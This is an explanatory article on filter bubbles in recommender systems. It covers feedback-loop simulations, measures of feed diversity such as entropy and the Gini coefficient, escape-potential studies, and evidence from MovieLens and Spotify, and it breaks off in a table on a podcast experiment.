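# Filter bubbles in recommender systems, and whether language models with world knowledge can reduce them

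## How a recommender comes to show less variety

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as the next video, the products on a shop's front page or the posts in a social feed. Most recommenders learn from engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and purchases, and they rank first the items each user seems most likely to engage with. A filter bubble forms when the recommender itself narrows the range of items it shows a user. Some researchers call this an "information cocoon".

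The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term and used it as the title of a 2011 book. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he described filters that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like, and so create "a unique universe of information for each of us". He granted that people have always favoured media that suit them, but thought three things were new. Each person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. Users cannot see the bubble, because sites do not disclose their guesses about them. And nobody chooses to enter it, in the way that a viewer chooses Fox News. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, one friend who searched Google for "BP" got investment news, while another got news of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He also left no definition that researchers could test, which has kept the argument going,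 according to *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024). *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes a later definition by Michiels and co-authors, in which a filter bubble is a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, on any dimension, that results from the choices of those who build, run or use the system.

An echo chamber is a narrowing that comes from people's own choices of whom to follow and what to read. The Reuters Institute's literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, uses active choice to distinguish it from a filter bubble. People may opt into an echo chamber, whereas ranking algorithms produce a filter bubble without any decision by the user. The distinction matters in practice because a company can reduce a filter bubble by changing its software but has much less power over what people seek out. The two are hard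 to tell apart in any single case, because a recommender learns from the user's own choices.

### One request, from history to retraining

LinkedIn's feed, which serves 1.2 billion members, shows how the parts of a recommender work together. When a member opens the app, the system fetches that member's history. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which this history is a sequence of up to 1,000 posts that the feed has shown the member, each followed by a record of what the member did with it.

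The next step is retrieval, in which a fast method picks some hundreds of candidates, because the system must answer within a few hundred milliseconds and can't examine every available post closely. The standard method is the "two-tower" model. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) traces it to large industrial systems such as YouTube's. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each item. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the items with the highest totals. Because the networks learn these numbers largely from who engaged with what, the method descends from collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on the behaviour of users with similar histories. The social network X (2026), which has published the code of its "For You" feed, runs such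 a search across all posts and adds recent posts from accounts the user follows.

A slower and more precise model then ranks the candidates. It can use facts about the pairing of user and item, such as how often this user has clicked on items with the same tag. A retrieval model has to do without these, as *OneMall* (2026), a description of the shopping recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains. For every candidate the ranking model estimates the probability of each possible action, and the system combines the estimates into one score:

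score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

X gives likes and reposts a positive weight when it scores posts, and blocks, mutes and reports a negative one. It then adjusts the order with further rules. One lowers the score of repeated posts by the same author, so the feed shows more authors, but their posts can still all be about the same topic.

The app displays the top of the list and logs how users respond. At LinkedIn, displayed posts become training examples labelled with the member's actions, though the engineers keep only one in ten of the posts that drew no click. They update the ranking models daily on the new data, so each day's feed depends on reactions to the previous day's feed, in a feedback loop. The loop's weak point is that users can react only to what the system displays. If a user hasn't clicked on an item, De Pasquale and colleagues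 note, the user may have disliked it or may never have seen it.

Some newer systems combine retrieval and ranking in one model. Baidu has run one of these, *UNIQUE* (2026), in its mobile app since February 2026. Combining the two stages removes the handover between them, but the model still learns from users' responses to earlier recommendations.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose a feed carries only sport and science, and starts by giving each half the space. The user clicks on 60% of the sport items and 50% of the science items. After each round, the system divides the next round's space in proportion to the clicks each topic received. If the first round shows 100 items on each topic, sport gets 60 clicks and science gets 50, so sport's share of the next round is 60/110, or about 55%.

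In general, if sport has a share s of the space, its share in the following round is

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.5(1 − s))

Each round multiplies the ratio of sport's share to science's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. After 10 rounds the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and sport fills 86% of the feed. After 20 rounds it is about 38 to 1, and sport fills 97%. The feed now contains hardly any science, even though the user's tastes have not changed and they would still click on half of the science items shown to them.

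The result depends heavily on assuming that the recommender does not explore, the user's tastes stay fixed, and the user never gets bored. Exploring means showing items whose appeal is uncertain in order to learn how much the user likes them, even though these recommendations are expected to be worse in the short term. The table gives sport's share of the feed when each assumption is dropped in turn.

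| Version of the example | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 55% | 71% | 86% | 97% |
| Exploration: the system always splits a fifth of the space evenly | 54% | 62% | 65% | 66% |
| Moving tastes: each round the click rate for sport rises by one point and that for science falls by one | 55% | 78% | 97% | over 99% |
| Boredom: the click rate for sport falls by one point for every two points of share above half | 55% | 64% | 68% | 70% |

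Exploration and boredom both stop the rise in sport's share at roughly two-thirds, while tastes that follow exposure make it rise about twice as fast. The example also assumes that the system counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each topic, and this assumption matters just as much. If the system divided space in proportion to click rates, sport's share would move to 55% and stay there. If it gave all the space to the topic with the higher rate, it would drop science after one round. Real rankers fall between these cases. They estimate rates, but they fill the screen from the top of a sorted list, and their estimates are least accurate for topics they seldom show.

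### The simulations behind the idea

In the late 2010s, researchers studied fuller versions of this loop, mostly in simulation because few had access to a live platform. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes stayed fixed, as in the two-topic example. At each step, every user picked one item based on its place in the list and a fairly accurate idea of how much they would enjoy it. The recommender trained only once in one condition, and in the other it retrained at every step on all the behaviour so far.

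They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both consumed divided by the number at least one consumed. For comparison, they ran an ideal recommender that ranked items by true enjoyment. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they were retrained repeatedly, it kept growing under every method except random recommendation, and the users gained no enjoyment. Users who fared worst relative to the ideal had generally become most like the user they were paired with.

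This result is often cited as evidence for filter bubbles, but it is only indirect evidence. It concerns people becoming more alike, which can happen while each of them still watches a wide range of films. It also fits poorly with Pariser's account, in which personalisation makes people less alike. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* distinguishes the range of one user's consumption from the difference between users, and treats the two as able to change independently.

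In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose level of interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. They call the user's interest "degenerate" if it drifts without limit from where it began. They proved that this happens under mild conditions for any item that the system keeps showing indefinitely. Roughly, it is enough that interest above some threshold has a chance of rising further and interest below it has a chance of falling further. They call this drift an "echo chamber", which is broader than the term's usual meaning. For items that the system keeps showing, the recommender determines how fast the user's interest drifts.

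Their simulation had one user, 100 items and five items on display at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item one way and a missing click moved it the other way, by an amount that varied from item to item. Under every recommender except a random one, both the items on display and the user's strongest interests soon shrank to the same five. Three results bear on design:

- Accuracy did not protect the user. A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests caused faster drift than two standard methods that learned by trial and error.
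- Exploration had mixed effects. A little random noise added to the perfect recommender sped the drift up, because it turned up items that were more habit-forming than the initial favourites. More noise slowed it down.
- A steady supply of new items slowed the drift under every recommender, but stopping it altogether also took exploration. When the pool grew in step with the number of items shown, the trial-and-error methods stopped the drift. The perfect recommender did not, at any rate of growth.

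All of this assumes that exposure increases interest. Jiang and colleagues did not test this assumption on people, and they acknowledge that a platform cannot observe interest directly.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) trained three recommenders on about a million film ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. They simulated users accepting some of the suggestions, added those films to the users' records, and repeated the cycle 20 times. The average popularity of the recommended films rose throughout, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone fell. If the recommendations are more popular than the existing data by an amount θ, and users add K new interactions to a record of size D, the average popularity of the data rises by Kθ/(D + K). The next round of training begins from that higher level.

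The genre mix in each user's record also moved steadily away from its starting point, and further for women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, than for men. Mansoury and colleagues note that the system's record of people's tastes shifted, not the tastes themselves. The simulated users could not reject a blockbuster because they disliked it, since their chance of accepting any film depended only on its place in the list.

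That study mainly tracked popularity bias, a tendency to recommend popular items more than users' tastes warrant. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition across 123 papers. Some researchers object to any emphasis on popular items, others only to an exaggerated one. The survey distinguishes the natural skew in the data, which exists because some films please more people than others, from the extra skew that a recommender adds. Popularity bias and filter bubbles can each occur alone. A listener whose feed has shrunk to obscure 1970s jazz is in a filter bubble with no popularity bias, while a front page of current hits from twenty genres has strong popularity bias but a wide range.

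*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these simulations, comes closer to measuring how varied one person's consumption is. It used Amazon purchases and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Simulated users took some items from the recommender and chose the rest themselves, and the recommender retrained at intervals. When the researchers held users' reliance on the recommender constant, each person's consumption became less varied over time, on both datasets and with every recommender tested. Comparing different users at the end of the runs can give the opposite impression, because those who had relied more heavily on the recommender sometimes had more varied consumption.

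That is the best support the simulations offer for the two-topic example, but it leaves some doubt about the cause. Heavier reliance changed the level of variety much more than it changed the rate at which variety fell. Also, when the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from things they had often chosen before, so some of the narrowing may be habit that the modellers built in.

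### Narrow tastes and narrow politics

A narrow range of topics and a narrow range of political views cause different harms, though Pariser discussed shopping, film rentals and news in a single argument and later writers have often kept them together. Someone whose video feed has shrunk to football misses music, hobbies and products they would have enjoyed, and the platform misses the chance to offer them. Someone who sees only one party's case loses touch with the opposing arguments, which also harms other citizens. The two kinds of narrowing can occur separately, since a feed that covers forty topics can show only one side of politics, and a feed that covers only politics can show both.

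De Pasquale and colleagues give a simple model of opinion in which a user's position is a number between 0 and 1. The system shows content from the extreme on the user's side of the midpoint, and each exposure moves the user a fraction of the way towards it. Two groups that start just either side of the midpoint end up at opposite ends. If the system picks a fifth of its content at random, opinions fluctuate at intermediate values instead, but some engagement is lost. In this model the user's opinion changes, whereas in the two-topic example only the contents of the feed changed. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that people engage most with what they agree with, but they acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it enrages them.

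Evidence about one harm is therefore of little use in judging the other. The Reuters Institute review found that algorithmic selection generally leads to slightly more varied news use, but this finding doesn't show how it affects the range of music, videos or purchases a person chooses.

### What a language model could add

In every version of the loop above, the recommender learns only from logs of behaviour on its own platform. *ReaSeq* (2025), a proposal for using language models in recommenders, describes such logs as a sparse and biased sample of what users do. If a viewer has never seen a pottery video on the platform, the log holds no direct evidence of whether that viewer would like pottery. Collaborative filtering can infer this only if similar viewers have seen pottery videos there.

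A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. To predict text well, the network has to learn a good deal about the subjects of the text, for example that bouldering and yoga attract some of the same people, that a certain film is based on a certain novel, or that new parents buy blackout curtains. The model's world knowledge is what it has learned from text outside the platform's behaviour logs. This knowledge is stored as numerical weights spread through the network, not as a list of facts that anyone can look up. It can be wrong or out of date, and it includes nothing about a particular user until someone supplies that user's history with the question. It also has popularity bias, since people write far more about famous films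 than about obscure ones.

A recommender can use language model technology without using a language model's knowledge of the world. X adapted its ranking model from the code of the language model Grok-1, but that ranker learns what is relevant from sequences of user engagement, so it remains inside the feedback loop. LinkedIn makes modest use of a language model's knowledge. Hertel and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, training it further to condense each member's written profile into numbers for the ranker. This helped most for members with little recorded activity, raising a standard measure of prediction accuracy by more than 2% for those with fewer than ten recorded actions. But the aim was to predict engagement better, and doing so can leave a feed as narrow as before.

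## Choosing a measure of how narrow a feed is

To test whether a recommender is narrowing someone's feed, a researcher must first measure the feed's range, which can be done in many ways. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) coded 40 empirical studies and found that some looked for narrower recommendations, some for narrower behaviour, and some for hardened preferences. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "the filter bubble" only because they looked for different things.

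In *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (2022), Michiels and co-authors reviewed the conceptual and empirical work and blamed its conflicting results on the vagueness of Pariser's thesis. They proposed the definition given earlier, a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations. This definition answers only some of the questions involved in choosing a measure.

### Five choices before any arithmetic

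The definition concerns recommendations, so a measure should capture exposure, meaning what the system shows. Many studies instead measure consumption, meaning what the user clicks or watches, which can differ widely from exposure. For example, a viewer who watches only football in a feed that offers forty topics has narrow consumption but broad exposure. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, also consider what users think, and argue that a limited feed is of interest only if it changes their views. This test is sensible for political news but too strict for entertainment, where the harm is missed enjoyment rather than changed beliefs.

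The measure should describe each person's feed before anyone takes an average, because the definition refers to "a user's" recommendations. Figures for the whole platform, such as the total number of different items it recommends, describe popularity bias and how similar users are to each other.

The definition also leaves open whether to measure topic or viewpoint. Stray and colleagues list measures of viewpoint from earlier research, including the share of a reader's news visits that go to sites of the opposite slant and the average slant of the videos YouTube recommends. They warn against confusing slant with diversity. Ten centrist articles have the same average slant as five from the left and five from the right, but only the second list contains any disagreement.

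The definition also doesn't specify how fine the categories should be. "Sport" and "second-division Spanish football" are both categories, and a feed can narrow at one level of detail but not at the other.

Finally, the measure can be a snapshot or a trend. A narrow feed on a single day may just reflect the user's narrow tastes, so the definition requires a fall in variety over time. Michiels and co-authors later built a regression model to estimate such trends from ordinary logs, in *How Should We Measure Filter Bubbles?* (2023). On two western European news sites, they found a small fall in the topic variety of users' recommendations in the first weeks.

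### Six measures

Suppose a feed shows a user ten items: four on sport, three on science, two on music and one on food. Some months later, eight of the ten items are on sport and two are on science.

Category entropy measures how evenly a list spreads over its categories. If p_c is the share of the list in category c, then

entropy = −sum over categories of (p_c × ln p_c)

Entropy is zero when every item falls in one category and highest when all categories have equal shares. The first list has an entropy of 1.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the second has 0.50. These numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, but raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used categories that would produce the same value. On that scale, the feed has gone from about 3.6 topics to about 1.6. Entropy also reflects changes that a count of topics would miss. A list split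 7, 1, 1, 1 still covers four topics, but its entropy is the same as that of a list with only 2.6 equally used ones.

The average distance between items needs a rule for how different any two items are. For a list of k items,

average distance = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (k(k − 1)/2)

If two items on the same topic are at distance 0 and any other two at distance 1, the first list scores 35/45, or 0.78, and the second 16/45, or 0.36. A finer distance rule could place football nearer to rugby than to opera, which categories can't do. Logé (2025), in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, objects that the raw value is hard to interpret and proposes dividing the total distance by the largest total that any list of the same length could reach. The proposal has no test results yet. It also takes the distances from the numbers that the recommender has learned about items.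 Those numbers come from engagement and change with retraining, so the score could fall because the feed narrowed or because the distances changed.

The share of impressions from new categories measures novelty. An impression is one display of an item to a user.

new-category share = impressions in categories the user has not met in the past W days / all impressions

If the user had seen only sport and science in that period, the first list scores 30% and the second scores zero. If W covers the user's whole history, the score will fall towards zero as the user sees more of the categories, however varied the feed is. A high score also doesn't guarantee serendipity, because the user may dislike everything new.

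The other three measures describe the platform as a whole. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, use all three alongside entropy. Overlap between two users is the Jaccard index from the previous section, applied to what they see instead of what they consume. Two five-item lists that share two items contain eight different items between them, so their overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The platform's figure is the average over all pairs of users. Catalogue coverage is simpler:

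coverage = different items shown to at least one user / items in the catalogue

Coverage treats an item with one viewer the same as an item with a million. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, corrects for that. If s_i is the number of users who see item i, n is the number of items in the catalogue and s̄ is the average of all the s_i, then

Gini = sum over all i and j of |s_i − s_j| / (2n²s̄)

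The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item has the same number of viewers and approaches 1 when a single item has nearly all the viewers. Four items with 4, 3, 2 and 1 viewers have a Gini of 0.25, while four with 8, 2, 0 and 0 have a Gini of 0.65. The calculation has to include items that nobody saw, because dropping the two zeros from the second example lowers its Gini to 0.30.

### When the measures disagree

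These measures can move in opposite directions because, as Yang and colleagues point out, users may each narrow into a different niche. For example, two users, Ana and Ben, might each see ten items from a catalogue of 40. At first, Ana's list has four items on sport, three on science, two on music and one on food. Ben's has the same 4, 3, 2, 1 split but leans towards music and food, and the two lists share four items. Later, Ana sees eight items on sport and two on science, Ben sees eight on music and two on food, and their lists no longer overlap.

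| Measure | Early | Later | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user's list | 1.28 | 0.50 | Each feed is narrower |
| Average distance within each list | 0.78 | 0.36 | Each feed is narrower |
| Overlap between the two users | 0.25 | 0 | Users are less alike |
| Catalogue coverage | 40% | 50% | The platform shows more of its catalogue |
| Gini coefficient | 0.66 | 0.50 | Attention is less concentrated |

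A company that tracked only the measures in the last three rows would report an improvement, even though both of its users had lost more than half their effective range.

The opposite pattern also occurs, at least in simulation. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) modelled users who consume increasingly similar items over time even without a recommender. Adding a recommender widened the range of items each user consumed but made different users' consumption more alike. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* simulates 1,000 users who each pick one item in each of 100 rounds, and represents each item's genre as a position on a number line. Recommenders that learned from past consumption pulled all users towards the popular middle of the line, without much changing the spread of genres each user consumed.

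Some researchers fold both aspects into one number. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* defines the strength of a filter bubble as

variance of users' average genres / average variance within each user's consumption

The ratio can rise even when individuals consume a wider range of items. One recommender in the study steered mainstream users towards niche items on both sides of their tastes. On average, individuals consumed a wider range than they did with no recommender, but the filter bubble score rose because the differences between users grew more. The two variances need to be reported separately to show whether people's feeds are narrowing.

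### Narrowing inside a topic

Suppose a feed shows five sport items, each on a different sport, and five music items, each in a different genre. A year later all the sport is football and all the music is rock. At the level of broad topics the entropy is 0.69 on both occasions, and nothing seems to have happened. At the level of individual sports and genres, it has fallen from 2.30 to 0.69. A simple identity connects the two levels:

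fine entropy = topic entropy + average entropy within each topic

where the average weights each topic by its share of the feed. Here 2.30 = 0.69 + 1.61 at the start, and the 1.61 has vanished. Reporting the two terms separately shows where a feed has narrowed.

*Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example of how this might happen. A simulated viewer interested in history watched one video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it was not about Soviet leaders.

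Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, looked for the same thing in real data from a large Chinese short-video app. The data covered 400 million interactions over a year by 400,000 users who had all joined on the same day. The app sorts its videos into 58 broad categories, 326 narrower ones and 512 narrower still. For each week and each category level, the researchers computed the share of available categories that a user had seen.

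Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that filter bubbles are worse in fine categories, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, summarise it that way. The trends over time point elsewhere. Coverage of the broad categories fell towards the end of the year. Coverage of the middle level rose enough to offset part of that fall, and coverage of the finest level stayed roughly flat. Sukiennik and colleagues illustrate this with a new user who likes games, films and music. By December the recommender has learned that the user prefers games, so the feed contains less film and music but more kinds of game. (Their discussion section describes the top-level bubble as one that "starts out narrow and expands over time", which fits their results only if the bubble expands and the range of topics shrinks.)

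Coverage of the fine categories was low all year. Most users saw under a tenth of them, compared with roughly a fifth of the broad ones. Sukiennik and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap comes from the shape of the category tree, because someone who never watches cookery can't see any of its subcategories. Low coverage of fine categories is therefore weak evidence of a bubble.

Two features of the study limit what it can show even about broad topics. The researchers left out videos that users skipped at once, so they measured something closer to consumption than exposure. They also counted a user as in a bubble in any week when that user saw fewer categories than the median user. At most half of all users can fall below the median, so if every user's range halved, the share in a bubble would not change. Changes in that share depend largely on how many users tie at the median. The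 researchers used the same threshold when they found that videos with likes, shares or comments showed more bubble formation than videos that people only watched, which led them to suspect that the recommender gives too much weight to explicit feedback.

### Bubble escape potential

None of the measures so far distinguishes a feed that has narrowed because the system confines the user from one that has narrowed because the user really does want only football. Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two cases with a measure called bubble escape potential, in a December 2025 paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. They consider a bubble worse if a user who tries to get out of it still sees little variety.

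They tested it on simulated users, in the following steps:

1. They took 1,000 active users from a public dataset, either film ratings from MovieLens or book reviews from Amazon, and trained a recommender on their records.
2. They picked 200 of these people at random and had a language model summarise each one's tastes. The model then played the part of each user.
3. In one run, the instructions told every simulated user to broaden their horizons and watch a few films outside their tastes. In the other, the same users relied on the recommender, taking its top suggestions first. The explorers also had the highest settings for activity and for variety-seeking, and the passive users had the lowest.
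4. Each run lasted eight rounds, and the recommender retrained on the new choices after each round.
5. In every round they counted the different categories that each user saw, and divided the explorers' total by the passive users' total. The escape potential is the average of this ratio over the eight rounds.

If the explorers see 12 categories on average and the passive users see 10, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio close to 1 means exploring hardly widens the feed, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a severe bubble. The users' tastes and the recommender are the same in both runs, so tastes alone can't explain the gap.

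More accurate recommenders had lower escape potential. On the film data, random recommendations scored 1.35, while TiCoSeRec, a model that predicts the next choice from the order of earlier ones, scored 1.24. Its top 20 suggestions included the film the user watched next about 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random recommendations. Other models that use the order of past choices also had high accuracy and low escape potential, while models that ignore order were less accurate and had higher escape potential.

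The random recommender scored 1.35. Its ratio should be 1, because it ignores what users do and so should show explorers and passive users equally varied lists. The explorers, whose activity was set to the maximum, probably looked through more pages and so saw more categories. When Feng and colleagues made the two sets of instructions milder, its score fell to 1.20, which fits this explanation. The measure can still rank recommenders under identical conditions, but part of each score reflects how much users scroll.

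Feng and colleagues also replaced between 10% and 90% of two recommenders' lists with random items, in steps. Escape potential fell slightly at first, was lowest at about 30% random items, and returned to its starting level near 70%, by which point accuracy had suffered badly. They conclude that mild randomness does not relieve filter bubbles. This conclusion is too strong for the result, because escape potential is a ratio. If random items raise the explorers from 12 categories to 14 and the passive users from 10 to 12, everyone sees more variety, yet escape potential drops from 1.20 to 1.17. Feng and colleagues consider it an advantage that the score stays the same when both groups widen in proportion, but this makes it unsuitable as the only test of a remedy meant to help people who make no effort.

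In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured escape potential on live platforms, using a different formula. They trained software agents to imitate how two real people watched short videos. Each agent went through 400 videos on an account, then another 400 with its behaviour reversed, lingering on videos it would have skipped and skipping those it would have watched. Escape potential here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of categories in the two phases. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

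| Platform | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, reversing the first agent's behaviour cut comedy from 17.5% of the feed to 6.25% and added a lot of music. This shows that the feed responded, but not that it became wider, since swapping one narrow niche for another would also score very highly. Zhao and colleagues also report no control run in which the behaviour stayed the same. Two samples of 400 videos from an unchanged feed would differ somewhat by chance. With about 150 categories, a rough calculation gives a difference near 0.1, which is about the second agent's score on Douyin. Because only two people were behind the agents, the ranking of the platforms is more a demonstration of the method than a finding about the platforms.

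### Signs of a bad measure

The most common error is to confuse how many items a user sees with how varied they are. Ten items drawn evenly from 20 topics will cover about 8 of them on average, and fifty will cover about 18, so counting topics makes light users look more trapped than heavy users. *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) reports that over seven days the share of users in a bubble held steady among active users and rose among those who watched fewer than three videos a day. People who watch so little can't cover many categories whatever the recommender does. A diversity score that rises with time spent in the app is a sign of this error, which can be avoided by comparing users over equal numbers of impressions.

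Users who leave can also distort a trend. If people with narrow feeds quit the app, average diversity among those who remain will rise even if no one's feed has widened. The trend for everyone active in a given week will then differ from the trend for people who stayed throughout. Sukiennik and colleagues suspect that a bias of this general kind caused a sudden jump in the last few weeks of their data.

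The mean score can also stay flat while half the users gain variety and the other half lose it, so the spread of scores needs monitoring too. If every user's score jumps on the same day, the most likely cause is a new version of the software that labels the items. Rescoring an old stored feed will show whether the labels have changed.

Other mistakes make the platform look better than it is. Engineers who have to raise the entropy of a list can do it by placing unfamiliar items at the bottom, where few people scroll. Measured exposure then improves, but clicks in new categories do not. Counting only items that appeared on the user's screen reveals the problem.

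The hardest error to spot is attributing a real narrowing to the wrong cause. A World Cup will fill feeds with football under any recommender, and Aridor and colleagues' simulated users narrowed their choices even without a recommender. Albert and colleagues say that researchers mostly look for the cause in the algorithm and seldom examine the app's interface, its stock of items or its editors' decisions. None of the formulas above can distinguish these causes. If a comparison group without personalised recommendations narrows just as fast, those recommendations are not the cause.

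## Testing whether the recommender narrows tastes and topics

People's tastes can narrow without a recommender. A new film fan may try many genres for a few months, then settle on horror. To find out how much a recommender adds to this narrowing, researchers need to know how the same people would have behaved without the recommender. Nobody can observe that directly, so each study has to approximate it, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they do so.

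### Followers, ignorers and random assignment

The easiest substitute for an experiment uses only a platform's ordinary logs. Researchers compare users who follow recommendations with users who ignore them, and attribute any difference to the recommender. But the two groups may contain different kinds of people, which could also explain the difference.

Take a platform where half the users are browsers and half are loyalists, and where the recommender has no effect on anyone. Over a year, browsers drift from 8 topics to 7, and loyalists from 4 to 2. If browsers make up 80% of the people who follow recommendations but only 20% of those who ignore them, then

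average loss among followers = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 topics

average loss among ignorers = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 topics

Suppose a recommender has no effect on variety, but browsers, who choose widely, follow its recommendations more often than loyalists, who stick to a few favorites. Comparing followers with non-followers would make the recommender seem to protect variety, and if loyalists followed it more often, it would seem to reduce variety. Measuring each group's change from its own starting point doesn't solve the problem, because the variety of what browsers and loyalists choose changes at different rates even without recommendations.

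Random assignment does help. The company chooses at random which users get personalised recommendations. Both groups then contain the same mix of browsers and loyalists, and both lose 1.5 topics on average, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. If the personalised group lost 2 topics instead, 1.5 would be drift and the other 0.5 would be due to the recommender.

The result of an experiment still depends on what the control group sees instead of personalised recommendations, which may be nothing or a list of popular items. The length of the experiment also matters, because a recommender needs time to retrain on behaviour that it has influenced. A two-week test can measure the effect of personalisation but shows little about this feedback loop.

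### Film ratings on MovieLens

The best-known comparison of followers and ignorers is Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring The Filter Bubble*. They used the rating histories of people on the film website MovieLens. In a summary of the work, Nguyen (2014) describes the main steps:

1. They dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens itself had picked those films to learn the user's tastes. They also dropped the next three months, when users might still be rating films they had seen before joining.
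2. They cut the rest of each history into blocks of ten ratings.
3. They classed users as followers if they had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and as ignorers if they had never taken any.
4. They compared the variety of films at the start and end of the histories, using a dataset that describes each film's content through tags.

The recommended films became slightly less varied over time. The films that users rated also became less varied in both groups, but less so among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Nguyen concluded that narrowing is a natural part of developing preferences and that recommenders can help counter it.

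The evidence for natural narrowing is fairly good, since people who took no recommendations narrowed too. Researchers who tracked only followers would have attributed all of their narrowing to the recommender. Aridor and colleagues built their simulation partly to explain this finding. The evidence that recommendations help is much weaker, because the browsers and loyalists above would produce the same pattern even if the recommender had no effect. Someone who never takes a suggestion may be using MovieLens to record films chosen elsewhere. Nguyen's dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), reports that followers also saw more varied recommendations. That variety could be a cause or a result of their broader tastes, since the site bases its recommendations on users' ratings.

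The same design has also produced the opposite result. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ge and co-authors split users as Nguyen had and found that the clicks of users who followed recommendations became more tightly clustered over time. The two platforms may really differ, or different kinds of people may follow recommendations on each. Viewing can also become more varied over time. *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity* (2018) adapted the MovieLens method to viewers who chose with little outside influence, and linked increases in variety to watching across several genres.

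### Songs on Spotify

Another approach compares two parts of the same person's behaviour, which removes differences between people. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) did this with the July 2019 listening histories of over 100 million users, restricting the analysis to paying subscribers. They counted listening as user-driven if it came from a search, the user's own collection or a playlist made by another user. They counted personalised playlists, radio stations, editors' playlists and charts as algorithm-driven, though human editors choose some of that music.

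To measure variety, the researchers represented each song as a list of 40 numbers learned from more than 850 million playlists. Songs that often appear together in playlists have similar numbers. A user's score is the average similarity between each song they played and the average of everything they played. A high score means narrow listening.

Anderson and colleagues found that algorithm-driven listening was narrower than user-driven listening for the vast majority of users. They also compared July 2018 with July 2019 and found that people whose listening had broadened had shifted from algorithm-driven sources towards their own playlists.

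The researchers acknowledge that neither result establishes a cause. People may put on a generated playlist when they want more of the same, and search when they want a change. A narrow playlist can also broaden someone's listening overall. A rock fan who adds a weekly playlist of only jazz hears more varied music than before, even though the algorithm-driven part is narrow. The paper includes a randomised experiment, but it tested whether recommendations work better for narrow or broad listeners, not whether they narrow anyone's listening.

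*Follow the guides* (2021) gives a reason to study algorithmic and editorial recommendations separately. In its data on music streaming, the two could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of user. It also compared users' listening with the output of popular French radio stations. Radio was usually more repetitive, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Personalised streaming may therefore look narrow compared with a listener's own searches but varied compared with radio, which it partly replaced.

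### Podcasts: a randomised experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen showed them a shelf labelled "Podcasts to Try". For about half of the users, a neural network picked the ten podcasts on the shelf based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country.

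| Outcome | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts streamed per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Entropy of each listener's categories | 0.62 | 0.55 | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Gini coefficient, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

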